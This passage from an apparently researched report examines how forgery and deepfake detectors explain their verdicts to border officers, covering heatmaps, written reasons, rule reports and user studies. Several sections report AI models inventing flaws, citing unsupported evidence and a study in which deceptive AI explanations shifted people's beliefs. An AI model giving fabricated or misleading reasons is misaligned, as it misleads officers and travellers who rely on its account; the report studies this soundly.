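The scar in the last row is the case to worry about at the booth. The attribution map correctly shows that the detector responded to the scar, but the officer wrongly takes this as evidence that the passport is forged. A localisation map instead predicts where the forgery is, with its own false alarms and misses. If it comes from a separate model, it may have nothing to do with why the score was 0.83.

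### From a grid of numbers to a red patch

Software enlarges the grid to the size of the photo before the officer sees it. On a photo 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 14-by-14 grid covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels, while the doubled edge of a lip may be only a few pixels wide. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, fills the space between cells with a gradual transition. In the toy map, a point halfway between the centre of the mouth (1.6) and its left corner (0.4) gets 1.0, although the detector calculated no value for that point. This step gives the patch its soft, rounded shape, regardless of the shape of the forgery.

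The software then rescales the values so that they fit a colour scale. Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, give two formulas for this. One is min-max scaling:

new value = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The lowest and highest values come from the same image, so every map ends up with a spot at 1, however weak the evidence was. Take a second photo, which is genuine. Its class activation map adds up to −3.5, a score of 0.03, and only the centre of the mouth is above zero, at 0.4. After Grad-CAM has set the negative cells to zero, the two photos compare like this:

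| Centre of the mouth | Flagged photo, score 0.83 | Genuine photo, score 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Value before rescaling | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Divided by the photo's own maximum | 1.0, full red | 1.0, full red |
| Both divided by 1.6 | 1.0, full red | 0.25, a faint tint |

With the usual rescaling, the mouth is just as red in the genuine photo as in the flagged one. The other formula, percentile scaling, replaces each value with its rank within the image. If red starts at the 95th percentile, about 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224-by-224 photo are red, whether the photo is forged or genuine.

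A fixed scale for all photos, as in the last row of the table, avoids this. An agency could set it by drawing maps for a few thousand genuine photos and reserving red for values that are rare among them. Officers would then see red patches less often, and the patches would be more informative. Some false alarms would still show red, because some genuine photos contain a region that strongly raises the score.

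Colour scales aren't standard either. Blue means low relevance in Seibold and colleagues' maps. One figure in the Grad-CAM paper shows strong evidence in red in most of its maps but in blue in two others. In other maps, blue marks evidence against the label. An officer who has worked with one system could easily misread another system's maps.

Many systems also apply a cut-off and colour only what is above it. Zhou and colleagues draw boxes around areas above 20% of the map's maximum, and Selvaraju and colleagues use 15%. Either cut-off leaves a second spot on the toy map between the eyes, where the value is 0.4, but a 30% cut-off removes it. Because these cut-offs are shares of the image's own maximum, none of them removes the red mouth on the genuine photo.

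The last step lays the colours over the photo, where they can cover the flaw that the officer is supposed to inspect. Some designs simplify the map further. In *Quantitative Metrics for Evaluating Explanations of Video DeepFake Detectors*, Baldassarre, Debard and colleagues showed people the same kind of heatmap blurred, reduced to its largest blobs, or summed up by face part, so that the whole nose or mouth gets one colour. In their small study, users preferred the blobs and the face parts. These are easier to read, but the neat outline of a mouth comes from software that locates face parts, and the detector may have reacted to only a few pixels in one corner.

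### Whether the map follows the detector

One way to check an attribution map is to change the regions it marks and score the image again. Petsiuk and colleagues turned this into two tests. The deletion test removes the most important pixels first and measures how fast the score falls. The insertion test starts from a blurred image, restores the most important pixels first and measures how fast the score rises.

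The deletion and insertion tests can give conflicting results for the same map. With Quickshift segments, Telnoff and colleagues' document maps scored well on deletion (0.073, where low is good) and very badly on insertion (0.080, where high is good). Probably the classifier's confidence drops sharply when almost any part of a page is blacked out, which would make nearly every map look good on deletion.

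Blanking out a region causes a further problem for forgery detectors, because a face with a grey square in it doesn't look genuine. Gowrisankar and Thing found that such changes could even raise a deepfake detector's accuracy. In *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection*, Tsigos, Apostolidis and colleagues (2024) therefore added faint noise to the highlighted segments instead, adjusting it step by step to push the detector towards "real". The noise should fool the detector more often if the map marks the right segments.

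Researchers compared five explanation methods on frames from manipulated videos, using 1,270 frames for each of four kinds of manipulation. On face swaps made with a neural network, the detector was 97.8% accurate before any noise was added. Adding noise to the top three segments chosen by LIME reduced its accuracy to 24.5%. Accuracy fell to 57.1% with Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, and to 68.6% with RISE. LIME also did best on most of the other fakes.

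LIME had an advantage because it worked with the same segments that the test altered, while the other maps had to be averaged over them. The results also don't include randomly chosen segments, so it is hard to know how much of each drop would have come from adding noise to any three segments. The ranking also depends on which version of the test is used. On a smaller sample, Tsigos and colleagues tried Gowrisankar and Thing's version, which takes the map from the original and alters the same places in the fake. LIME fell from first place to last on the same kind of face swap.

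Seibold and colleagues could change a morph more cleanly because they still had the genuine photos used to make it. They replaced the pixels that each map ranked highest with the matching pixels from a genuine photo and blended the edges. Sensitivity maps, which mark the pixels where a small change would alter the output most, were best at changing the detector's decision, followed by Focused LRP and then ordinary LRP. But Focused LRP was best at reducing the activity of the neurons that respond to traces of morphing. So one map best predicts what will change the score, and another best finds the flaws. Seibold and colleagues think the map that finds the flaws is more useful to a human operator.

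*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed another check, which replaces the detector's learned weights with random numbers and draws the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the detector learned. Some popular methods failed this check, including Guided Backpropagation, according to the 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. Guided Backpropagation produces crisp outlines by passing only positive gradients back through the network, and the outlines look much the same whether or not the network has learned anything.

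The verdict depends partly on the pictures used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the check with pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the right label. Guided Backpropagation passed, because the trained network's map highlighted that object and the random network's map didn't. A method's result on ordinary photos may therefore be a poor guide to its result on passport portraits, which all have a face in the same place. An agency would have to run the check on its own detector and photos.

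### Whether the red falls on the forgery

A map can accurately show what the detector relied on and still miss the forgery. To test for this, Baldassarre and colleagues combined real and fake versions of the same video so that only one part of the face was fake, then measured whether the heatmap fell on that part. This is the right test for a localisation map. For an attribution map, Petsiuk and colleagues argue that overlap with the "correct" area doesn't prove the map shows what the network relied on. If a network recognises cars by the road beneath them, for example, a map that accurately marks the road will score badly for overlap with the car.

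The objection holds for a developer who wants to understand the detector, but it is less useful to an officer who needs to find the forgery. If the detector relies on the lighting in the photo booth, a faithful map will highlight the background, and the best use of that map is to persuade the agency to fix the detector.

When nobody knows which pixels are fake, researchers often use people's judgement instead. Semenova's bachelor thesis at Leiden University, *Measuring Human–Model Alignment of Post-hoc Deepfake Evidence under Controlled Compression* (2026), used 1,754 frames from fake videos in which people had clicked on visible flaws. Semenova blurred each cell of a 7-by-7 grid in turn and recorded how much the detector's score changed. In the largest of three sets, 81% of the clicks fell in the fifth of the cells where blurring changed the score most.

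By chance, about 20% of clicks would land in the most sensitive fifth, but that baseline is too low because people and detectors both focus on the middle of the face. Semenova therefore also swapped the clicks between frames. The swapped clicks landed in the most sensitive fifth 64% of the time, so about 17 percentage points of the agreement were specific to the flaw in the frame. The maps also record only the size of each change, so a cell that made the face look more genuine can turn just as red as one that made it look fake.

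The thesis also examined compression, which smooths away fine traces. Strong compression changed the detector's label on 14% of the frames in that set and lowered the average score from 0.39 to 0.34. The maps agreed with the clicks as well as before, at 82%. But even before compression, the detector had labelled only 36% of these fake frames as fake, so a map can stay in a sensible place while the score is wrong. The thesis didn't test printing and rescanning a passport photo, which causes a different kind of damage.

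Poletti and colleagues published a broader comparison in May 2026. They showed 100 people a set of 52 AI-generated images, asked each participant to mark one or two places with traces of AI generation and explain the choice, and compared the marks with maps from 16 attribution methods. The marks and maps agreed most closely on images without people. When an image included a person, participants tended to look at the face and hands, while the detectors often relied on something else.

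They also grouped the marks by the reasons people gave. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, even the best pairing of detector and map method scored only 0.38 for marks about texture and detail and 0.18 for marks about the background. The maps also often differed from one method to another. Grad-CAM and related methods gave similar maps, while some masking methods gave very different ones for the same detector and image. A vendor can therefore change which area is shown in red by switching map methods, without changing the detector.

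Low agreement could mean that the detector uses cues people can't see, that the map misrepresents the detector, or that people marked harmless oddities. Poletti and colleagues set out to measure only whether a map looks sensible to people. They treat its faithfulness to the detector as established by the papers that introduced each method, but the tests with noise and random weights give reason to be less confident of that faithfulness.

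### Fakes with no single altered spot

Risk maps are useful for a forged date of birth or a pasted portrait, where the altered part is surrounded by a genuine document. In a fully synthetic face, every pixel is fake, so a perfect localisation model would mark the whole image, which is correct but doesn't show the officer where to look. An attribution map would still highlight some region. If it highlights the left ear, the detector's strongest cue was there, but the right ear is just as artificial. A reviewer who mistakes the attribution map for a localisation map may conclude that someone retouched one ear in a photo of a real person.

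Morphs are closer to synthetic faces than to pasted portraits, because blending two faces changes nearly all of the face. Seibold and colleagues point out that there is no correct answer to compare a map with, since nobody can say which regions, or how many, would have to be swapped back. A map can usefully mark the places where the blending left visible traces. Myhrvold, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Visualization for Morphing Attack Detection*, applied ordinary LRP to a morph detector and found that the detector used only a small part of the image, usually around the eyes, nose and mouth. Areas of the face that are blank on the map can therefore still be blended.

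Some traces have no specific location. Any image can be broken down into waves, with low frequencies carrying broad shading and high frequencies carrying fine detail. A ripple that changes the brightness by one level in 255 and repeats every four pixels across a whole photo would be invisible, but it would appear as a sharp peak in a chart of the photo's frequencies. A detector could use that peak, but a coloured overlay could not highlight a particular spot as the source, because the ripple covers the whole photo.

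In *FX-MAD* (2025), Huber, Neto and colleagues measured how much each frequency band influenced the comparison of two photos, using two face-matching networks and six kinds of morph. They found that the networks relied on different bands for morphs than for genuine pairs, and they could detect morphs from that difference alone, without training on labelled examples. *Beyond Spatial Explanations* (2024) reports a similar pattern for three kinds of morph, with importance spread over a wider range of frequencies than for genuine images.

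A screen could display this as a bar chart of frequency bands, but an officer can't check a passport's high frequencies by eye, so she would have to trust the detector. *FD-MAD* describes a morph detector that analyzes frequencies within separate regions of the face. This would at least allow a system to identify a region, though that region may not have a flaw that anyone can see.

### Whether maps help people predict the detector

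If a map explains a detector, people who have seen the detector's maps should be able to guess what it will do with a new image. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) recounts a demonstration from the LIME paper, in which LIME's developers deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. People trusted the classifier less after seeing its maps. This result was encouraging, but it came from a classifier with one glaring fault.

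Alqaraawi and colleagues gave 64 online participants a harder task. For each of 14 photos, participants saw 12 similar photos with the network's results, then predicted whether the network would recognise a cat or a horse in the new photo. Half of them also saw LRP maps of the 12 examples. Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without maps and 50% for guessing. The maps helped people notice particular features, such as an animal's outline or parts of the body, but people can know that a feature matters without knowing how much of it the network needs.

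Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, tested three methods of making saliency maps on 166 graduates in information and communication technology. Participants saw maps for three images of a category and predicted which of six further images the network would classify correctly. They were wrong on about 37% of the images with Grad-CAM, 39% with Guided Backpropagation and 40% with LIME. Their estimates of the network's accuracy on each category were off by 18 to 21 percentage points on average. No group worked without maps, so the study can't show whether any of the three methods was better than no map.

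Grad-CAM gave the best estimates of accuracy, but neither people's ratings of the maps nor the mathematical tests would have shown this. The groups were equally satisfied with their maps and trusted them equally, and Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of the seven measures that Kares and colleagues calculated, including the deletion test.

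## Explaining in words, rules and comparisons instead of maps

A red patch shows an officer where to look, but she still has to work out what is wrong there. A sentence such as "the lower lip has a double edge" tells her where the flaw is and what it is. Words can also describe problems that no map could mark, such as a payslip whose deductions don't match its totals. *DocShield* (2026), which describes a system for detecting forged receipts, contracts and official notices, criticises earlier methods for largely ignoring contradictions in the text.

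Research competitions have started to score detectors on their explanations. According to *Team MSU GenText-Forensics Challenge 2026 Technical Report* (2026), entrants in a contest to detect forged documents get separate scores for the verdict, the pixels they flag, the explanation and the report as a whole. *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2026) asks for two explanations of each image, a technical one for analysts and a short one for everyone else.

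### How a model learns to give reasons

The reasons come from vision-language models, which take in an image and a question and write an answer. Developers can train one on many fake images, each paired with a good explanation. *XPlainVerse* (Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues, 2026) used other models to write such explanations for 530,000 fakes. One model proposed an edit to a real photo of an everyday scene, such as adding a construction crane to a street, and an editing model carried it out. Further models compared the two pictures and discarded more than half of about 609,000 edits, for example because the requested object was missing or too much else had changed.

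The model that wrote the explanation was given the fake, the original photo, the edit instruction and a list of the differences. For the crane, it wrote several technical sentences about missing shadows, blurred beams and mismatched lighting. In the plain version, the crane "looks like a sticker that was placed on top of the picture".

A detector trained on these texts must write the same kind of explanation from the fake alone, because nobody at the booth has the unedited photo. It may then describe a flaw that such edits usually leave, whether or not this picture has it.

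Hopf, Wu and Timofte (2026), in *Specialist-Generalist Fusion with Outcome-Supervised Rationales for Deepfake Detection*, did without example explanations. Their model writes a reason and then answers "yes" or "no" to the question of whether the image is a deepfake. During training it writes several answers for each image, and the training reinforces those with the highest reward:

reward = layout + 0.01 × (1 − |l − p|)

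Here layout is 1 if the answer has the required format, l is 1 for a fake and 0 for a real image, and p is the model's probability that the image is fake. Suppose the image is fake and the model writes two answers. One cites a doubled lip that is in the image, and the other describes a normal ear as distorted. If both lead to p = 0.9, both earn 1.009, because the formula doesn't check the reason. Training can still improve the reasons indirectly, because an accurate description may make the right verdict more likely.

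The suspicion score was also less accurate when the model wrote a reason first. The score comes from the logits for "yes" and "no", and after a written reason it was almost always close to 0 or 1. The AUC, for which 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.935 to 0.816. Hopf and colleagues therefore take the score without asking for a reason first, and treat the reason as optional. If an agency did the same and showed both on one screen, the score and the reason would come from separate runs of the model, so the reason might not explain the score.

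### Whether the flaw is really there

In *Defake-o3*, Deng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview fake images, told it they were fake, and asked it to point out the evidence. Some of its claims described normal hands or correctly printed text as defective. Others didn't match the part of the image they referred to, or cited something common in genuine photos, such as smooth skin. Smooth skin is the most awkward of these for an officer, because she can confirm that the skin is smooth even though this is poor evidence of a forgery.

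A model can also give a reason for every false alarm. *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (2026) reports that the model LEGION marked and described flaws in every image, including the real ones, probably because its developers had trained it only on fakes. It sometimes described hands that weren't in the picture.

To measure how good the reasons are, Narang and colleagues break each one into entities, which are the parts of the image it blames, and evidence claims, which are the flaws it describes there. They compare these with a reference explanation:

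score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's items that the reference supports, and recall is the share of the reference's items that the model mentions. The formula gives an EntityScore for the parts and an EvidenceScore for the flaws.

Suppose the reference explanation for a passport photo lists a double edge on the lower lip and smeared lashes on the left eye, while the model's explanation lists overly smooth lips, a blurred ear and a crooked collar. Only the mouth appears in both, so precision is 1/3 (one of the model's three entities), recall is 1/2 (one of the reference's two), and the EntityScore is 0.40. The EvidenceScore is zero because none of the flaws match. A reviewer who checked only whether the model's explanation mentioned the mouth would think the model had done fairly well.

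The results for one of the models they trained, Qwen-3.5-4B, show how an explanation can go wrong while still reading well:

| Measure (1 is best) | Fakes from familiar generators | Fakes from unfamiliar generators |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the verdict (F1) | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Overall similarity to the reference text (BERTScore) | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| EntityScore | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| EvidenceScore | 0.37 | 0.22 |

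F1 uses the same formula to combine the share of flags that are right with the share of fakes caught. On unfamiliar fakes, the verdicts became much less accurate and the evidence score fell by 40%, but the text stayed nearly as close to the reference as before. An officer couldn't tell from the style of the sentences that the detector was unreliable on these fakes.

The evidence scores are low partly because it is hard to score well on the measure. A small language model compares the detector's explanation with the reference without looking at the image, so a real flaw that the reference omits counts against the detector. Human explanations also differ. When five people each explained the same ten fakes, their EvidenceScore against one another was only 0.44. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing conditions than for estimating how many claims are false.

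Hopf and colleagues tried to estimate that more directly. They took 40 images that people had already annotated and asked Gemini whether the model's reason shared at least one flaw with the human explanation. Gemini found no shared flaw in three images (7.5%). This test is lenient, since a reason with one real flaw and two invented ones would pass. Gemini also checked 20 reasons claim by claim and judged that the image supported 95.7% of the claims, compared with 96.4% for reasons written by people. Three computer-vision experts rated the model's reasons slightly below the human ones, at 3.57 against 3.83 out of 5.

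The researchers also covered the region that each reason named and scored the image again. On 50 images, the resulting error was 45% larger than when they covered a comparable part of the face, which suggests that the reasons often named regions that mattered to the verdict. But the detector had classified all 50 images correctly, as it had the images that the experts rated. These tests therefore don't show what the reasons look like on false alarms, which is what the officer most needs to know.

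General-purpose models have become better at judging whether an image is fake. In *LLMs Are Not Yet Ready for Deepfake Image Detection* (Tariq, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the chatbots of the time often missed fakes, and some confidently gave wrong reasons or pointed to irrelevant parts of the image. In *Beyond Generation*, Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026) report that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, could pick the synthetic portrait from a pair with one real face 82.5% of the time on average, and 97.9% of the time for the easiest generator. A border officer's task is harder because she can't assume that exactly one of two photos is fake, and she may be looking at a morph, which is not a fully synthetic face.

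A model that gives more accurate verdicts doesn't necessarily give better reasons for them. Gemini 3 Flash, which had no special training for the task, did much better than the trained models on XPlainVerse's unfamiliar fakes, with an F1 of 0.72. However, its EvidenceScore was only 0.14.

Deng and colleagues try to reduce invented flaws by rewarding their detector partly for the reasons it gives. The detector zooms in on suspicious areas and attaches each claim to a box on the image. For the training data, three people voted on every claim, judging whether the text matched the box and whether the flaw was specific to AI images. A second model learned to predict the share of votes each claim received (0.67 if two of the three accepted it), and its predictions became part of the detector's reward. The detector may also call an image fake without listing any local flaw, which is better than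 inventing one. They report that this makes its evidence easier to verify. For an officer, a box around the lower lip with the words "double edge" is about the most useful form a written reason can take, because she can look at the lip and disagree.

The wording should also depend on the reader. In Narang and colleagues' survey, 74% of ratings favoured the technical version for analysts and 8% the plain one. For ordinary users, 47% favoured the plain version and 38% the technical one. These figures only record preferences, and the same raters preferred the machine's technical explanations to human ones by about two to one. A plain explanation also gives only one cue, so if that cue is false, a first-line officer has nothing else to check. Phrases like "strongly suggests" don't help the officer much, because they don't come from an agreed scale like the verbal ones some forensic experts use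 in court.

### A rule report, line by line

A rule report can't contain a flaw invented in the same way, because a program fills it in with values read from the file. *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* applies this approach to French sick-leave certificates, which online medical platforms issue as PDFs. The developers collect genuine certificates from each platform and record how that platform's software builds the PDFs. The program then compares each new certificate with the record for the platform that supposedly issued it.

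In one test case, a forger opens a certificate in an online design tool, changes the date and exports the file again. The program finds these differences:

| Property | Observed | Expected | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that wrote the file | Canva | pypdf | 70 |
| Trace of a known editing tool | Present | Absent | 85 |
| Modification date | Present | Never present | 80 |
| Font families | Includes DejaVu Sans | Courier and Helvetica only | 65 |
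| Number of fonts | 4 | At most 3 | 55 |

The top three rows belong to the metadata module and the other two to the font module. Each module's score is its highest number of points, because several rules often react to the same edit. That gives 85 for metadata and 65 for fonts, while the other modules find nothing and score 0. The total is whichever is higher, the weighted average of the modules or 90% of the highest module score:

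total = max[(0.35 × 85 + 0.30 × 65) / 1.30, 0.9 × 85] = max[37.9, 76.5] = 76.5

The 1.30 is the sum of all the modules' weights, including those that found nothing. Totals up to 49 count as "authentic", those above 49 and up to 69 as "suspicious", and anything higher as "falsification", so this certificate counts as a "falsification".

A caseworker can check the report without understanding the formula. She can open the file's properties, see the word "Canva" and ask the platform whether it ever uses that tool. But she could easily think that all five lines of evidence contributed to the total of 76.5, when the trace of the editing tool alone produces it. In the developers' tests, the weighted average never exceeded the formula's other term, so agreement between modules never raised a score.

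The report also doesn't show that anyone changed the date. An unaltered certificate could also get 76.5 if an employee had exported it from the same tool, perhaps to make the file smaller.

The program relies mainly on the expected values in an issuer's record to tell genuine certificates from forged ones. When the developers ran the same modules without that record, every certificate scored 49.5, whether it was genuine or forged. The program had to use general rules, such as treating any later revision or any known conversion tool as suspicious. Genuine certificates break these rules too. One of the two platforms in the test adds a revision whenever it signs a certificate, and the other's software leaves unused objects in the file. A general rule could contribute at most 55 points, and 0.9 × 55 = 49.5, just above the limit for "authentic". The program therefore labelled every certificate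 suspicious, and raising the limit to 59 would have made it label them all authentic.

With the records, the program flagged all 300 of the less careful forgeries and none of the 60 genuine certificates. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the developers generated all the certificates themselves, and certificates from the same platform with the same type of forgery always got the same result. The 300 forgeries therefore amount to ten different cases. The developers also tried a more careful forgery, which reused a font already on the page and restored the original metadata. The program gave all 60 of these a score of 0 and labelled them "authentic". That label means only that the file is consistent with the platform's record, and caseworkers should see this explanation on their screen.

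### Showing something to compare it with

An agency can also put the suspect item next to a reference and let the reviewer judge the difference. For a document, the reference is usually a genuine specimen, as on INTERPOL's Quick Check Card, and for a face it is a trusted photo. The system finds the right reference, lines up the two images and perhaps enlarges the part that raised the score. The officer can then see, for example, that the letters in the suspect date are thicker than those on the specimen.

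Comparing a passport with a specimen only works if the specimen is of the same design. Countries redesign their passports, so an officer who compares a genuine older passport with a specimen of the new design will find many differences and may wrongly suspect it. Comparing faces can also lead to the opposite error. A morph resembles both of the people whose photos were blended to make it, so seeing it side by side with one of their faces may reassure the officer that the photo is genuine.

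The software can also show the officer known forgeries that resemble the suspect item. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, as FLiD does for the fields of an identity card, and the software finds the stored forgeries with the most similar lists. If one has the same background, the same stain and a different name, the officer has probably found a template that somebody is reusing. She can check the match by eye, and it is much stronger evidence than a high score.

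But every image has a nearest forgery, just as every rescaled map has a red spot. Suppose the closest forgery to a traveller's photo is at a distance of 0.31 and the closest genuine photo is at 0.29. The forgery looks alarming only if the officer can't see the genuine photo, so agencies should show the nearest genuine items beside the nearest forgeries. Two images can also be close because they have similar lighting or came from the same scanner. A forgery made with a new tool may have no close match, which an officer could wrongly take as a sign that the photo is genuine.

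### Separate views of shape, texture and frequency

*Face Feature Visualisation of Single Morphing Attack Detection* (Tapia and Busch, 2023) proposed showing a suspect face in several views, including its shape, texture and frequencies. A shape view brings out edges, so the ghosted outline of a nostril may be easier to see. A frequency view can reveal a regular pattern that no map could locate.

A common way to make a texture view is to compare each pixel with its eight neighbours and write 1 for a neighbour that is at least as bright and 0 for one that is darker. If the pixel has a brightness of 100 and its neighbours, going clockwise, have 120, 118, 99, 97, 95, 98, 101 and 115, the result is 11000011. This is the binary form of 195, which becomes the pixel's new shade of grey. Blending two faces tends to smooth the skin and change these patterns.

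The views come from the photo, not from the detector's decision, so they don't explain the 0.83. They give a trained examiner other ways to look for the flaw. An untrained officer would have little idea what a genuine cheek should look like in such a view, and printing and scanning also change texture and frequencies. She may find it easier if the software exaggerates a flaw that is already visible. The next section covers an experiment in which researchers did this with fake videos.

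### How written reasons change people's judgement

The most relevant experiments on written reasons used news stories and headlines, not documents or faces, so they can only suggest what might happen at a border.

Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, asked 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists to judge eight news items, first alone and then with help from a simulated AI that was right about six of them. Some participants saw only the AI's truthfulness rating. Others also saw either highlighted passages and a readability rating, or a short explanation that people had written as an idealised version of what a future system might produce.

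With the AI's help, the crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82%, while the journalists' barely changed, from 88% to 89%. These figures combine all three versions of the screen, so they don't isolate the effect of the explanations. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that written explanations brought crowdworkers close to the journalists' level, because the gap was no longer statistically significant. But the gap wasn't significant with the rating alone either, and each version had only eight to ten journalists, too few to detect a modest difference. Directly comparing crowdworkers with and without the written explanation would be more convincing.

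The effect on trust was clearer. Crowdworkers trusted the AI more when it came with a written explanation, and they followed its wrong ratings more often than journalists did. A later study of 406 people, *Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025), found that participants considered the explanations useful and clear, but the explanations didn't consistently improve their performance and could make them overconfident.

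*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of an AI's reason from the effect of its label. 589 people rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) and could revise each rating after seeing feedback from an AI. One group saw only a label, such as "This is false". The other also saw a reason for the label, written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Some of the labels were deliberately wrong.

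For news headlines, a wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a reason raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking weren't significantly better protected. The researchers had selected relevant, coherent reasons from GPT-3's output, so the average unfiltered reason might have persuaded fewer people. However, current models write far more convincingly.

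An officer can look at the lip, while these participants had only the headline and what they already knew. That should make it easier for her to reject an invented double edge, if she has time to look and the supposed flaw is large enough to see. Danry and colleagues also found that reasons had less effect when they didn't logically support the label. Officers could learn to recognise reasons of this kind, such as "The skin is smooth, so the photo is a morph."

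## Experiments that showed people risk maps of suspect faces

An officer can check a red patch against the face in front of her, but the patch may not improve her decision. Four experiments have tested whether visual aids help people tell real faces from fake ones, with mixed results. Maps made no difference in one, seemed to partly offset the harm from wrong scores in another, and raised accuracy in a third. In the fourth, people caught 95% of the fakes. The results probably differ mostly because of how often the detector was right and how much of the answer the display gave away. All four experiments tested ordinary volunteers, and none used morphs.

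### A label that helped a little and a map that didn't

*The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest of the four experiments, in which 1,560 people recruited online judged whether each photo showed an authentic or a synthetic face. The synthetic faces came from six generators, all older than today's tools.

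In the main part of the experiment, 1,260 people each judged 18 faces without help and then 18 more with help. Each set had six authentic faces and 12 synthetic ones. Participants had to spend at least ten seconds on each face and draw over the regions that had led them to their answer. Nobody told them whether their answers were right.

Of the people who received help, some saw a one-sentence label saying that the AI predicted the image to be synthetic or authentic. Others saw a class activation map over the face, with red for the regions that most influenced the detector. The rest saw both. Each map was an animation that faded between maps from ten trained models over ten seconds.

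Developers had also trained two kinds of detector, one in the usual way and one to concentrate on regions that people consider important. The ordinary detector was right about 50% of the time and the human-guided one about 60%.

| Help | Average accuracy | p-value for the change from no help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | |
| Map | 56% | 0.315 |
| Map and label | 56% | 0.369 |
| Label | 59% (ordinary detector), 61% (human-guided) | 0.011 |

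The p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the help had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. Only the label shown without a map had a p-value below 0.05. But each p-value compares people with their own unaided performance. An agency deciding whether to add maps to its screens would need a direct test of the label alone against the label with a map, which Boyd and colleagues don't report.

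The mix of images may also make the labels look more helpful than they were. Two thirds of the faces were synthetic, so somebody who answered "synthetic" every time would have scored 67%, more than the average of any group. On a subset of the images, people who saw the human-guided detector's labels correctly identified 57% of the synthetic faces and 63% of the authentic ones. Without help, people correctly identified 52% and 66% across all the images. Some of the gain may therefore come from people answering "synthetic" more readily.

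The map added nothing, apparently because people generally agreed with the detector more often when they saw the map and label together than when they saw the label alone. Boyd and colleagues suggest that the map made people more confident in the detector's answer. That would be useful with a good detector, but this one was wrong 40 to 50% of the time.

The map without a label had a more basic problem, because it showed which areas had influenced the detector's result but not what the result was. A red mouth could mean that the mouth had contributed to a result of "authentic".

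Making the maps more sensible to people didn't help either. The human-guided detector's maps were closer to the regions participants drew themselves, with an average squared difference of 0.13 compared with 0.24 for the ordinary detector, but accuracy was still about 56%. People already concentrated on the eyes, nose and mouth, whether their answers were right or wrong, so a map that marked the same places may have added little.

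Boyd and colleagues offer another explanation, that people are good at recognising faces and can spot odd features unaided. This fits the two easiest generators, whose faces people identified as synthetic 90% and 94% of the time without help, but not StyleGAN2, whose faces they identified only 25% of the time. People accepted StyleGAN2's faces as authentic more often than they accepted the authentic ones, so a map could have helped them a lot.

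### A score that was wrong half the time

An average over all the images can hide opposite effects on the faces that the detector gets right and those it gets wrong. Brna (2025) looked at the two groups separately in *The Impact of Neural Network Visualizations on User Decision Making*, a master's thesis at Brno University of Technology.

Brna excluded 56 people for incomplete answers or for finishing suspiciously fast or slowly, which left 204 in the analysis. Seventy judged 60 faces with no help. Another 67 saw a score next to each face, presented as the probability that the face was fake. The last 67 saw the score and a risk map made with Grad-CAM++. The instructions for both assisted groups included a warning that the detector could be wrong. Half the faces were genuine, and the other half were face swaps and similar manipulations taken from videos.

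Brna trained two detectors, which were right on about 92% and 93% of their own test images. A random selection of faces would have included few of their mistakes, so Brna chose 30 faces per detector to include many more mistakes. Each detector's faces were divided evenly among five score bands, from 0–20% to 81–100%, with three genuine faces and three fakes in each band. A face with a score of 90% was therefore no more likely to be fake than one with a score of 10%, and a participant who knew that would have ignored the score.

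| Accuracy | No help | Score | Score and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces the detector got right (median) | 72% | 78% | 78% |
| Faces the detector got wrong (median) | 60% | 52% | 57% |
| All faces (mean) | 66.6% | 64.8% | 65.9% |

The overall differences were not significant (p = 0.294), which is unsurprising because following a worthless score can't help much on average. In the top two rows, people with the score did six percentage points better than the unaided group when the detector was right and eight points worse when it was wrong. People who had the map as well also did six points better when the detector was right, but only three points worse when it was wrong.

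If that pattern is real, the map worked as intended. A participant who sees a score of 85% has no reason to doubt it from the number alone, but can doubt it when the map's red patch falls on a harmless shadow. Brna concludes that the maps reduced blind trust in the detector.

The statistics support that conclusion only weakly. When the detector was wrong, people who saw only the score did significantly worse than people with no help, and people who also saw the map did not. But the five-point difference between the score alone and the score with a map wasn't significant (p = 0.170), so it could be chance.

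Brna has one significant result for the map, from a measure that also takes people's confidence into account. Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The measure converts the rating to points and adds them for a right answer or subtracts them for a wrong one:

points = ± (confidence − 1) / 4

A person who gives a rating of 4 ("very" sure) gains 0.75 points if right and loses 0.75 if wrong. A rating of 1 counts as a guess and neither gains nor loses points. On the 30 faces that the detector got wrong, the median was 0.108 points with no help, −0.031 with the score alone and 0.048 with the score and map. The difference between the score alone and the score with the map was just significant (p = 0.048).

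But Brna also tried several related measures. The map didn't significantly increase how often people overruled wrong scores (p = 0.187), or how often they rejected wrong scores of 61–80% (p = 0.099) or 81–100% (p = 0.297). One result just below 0.05 among several above it is a good reason to repeat the experiment before deciding to buy the software.

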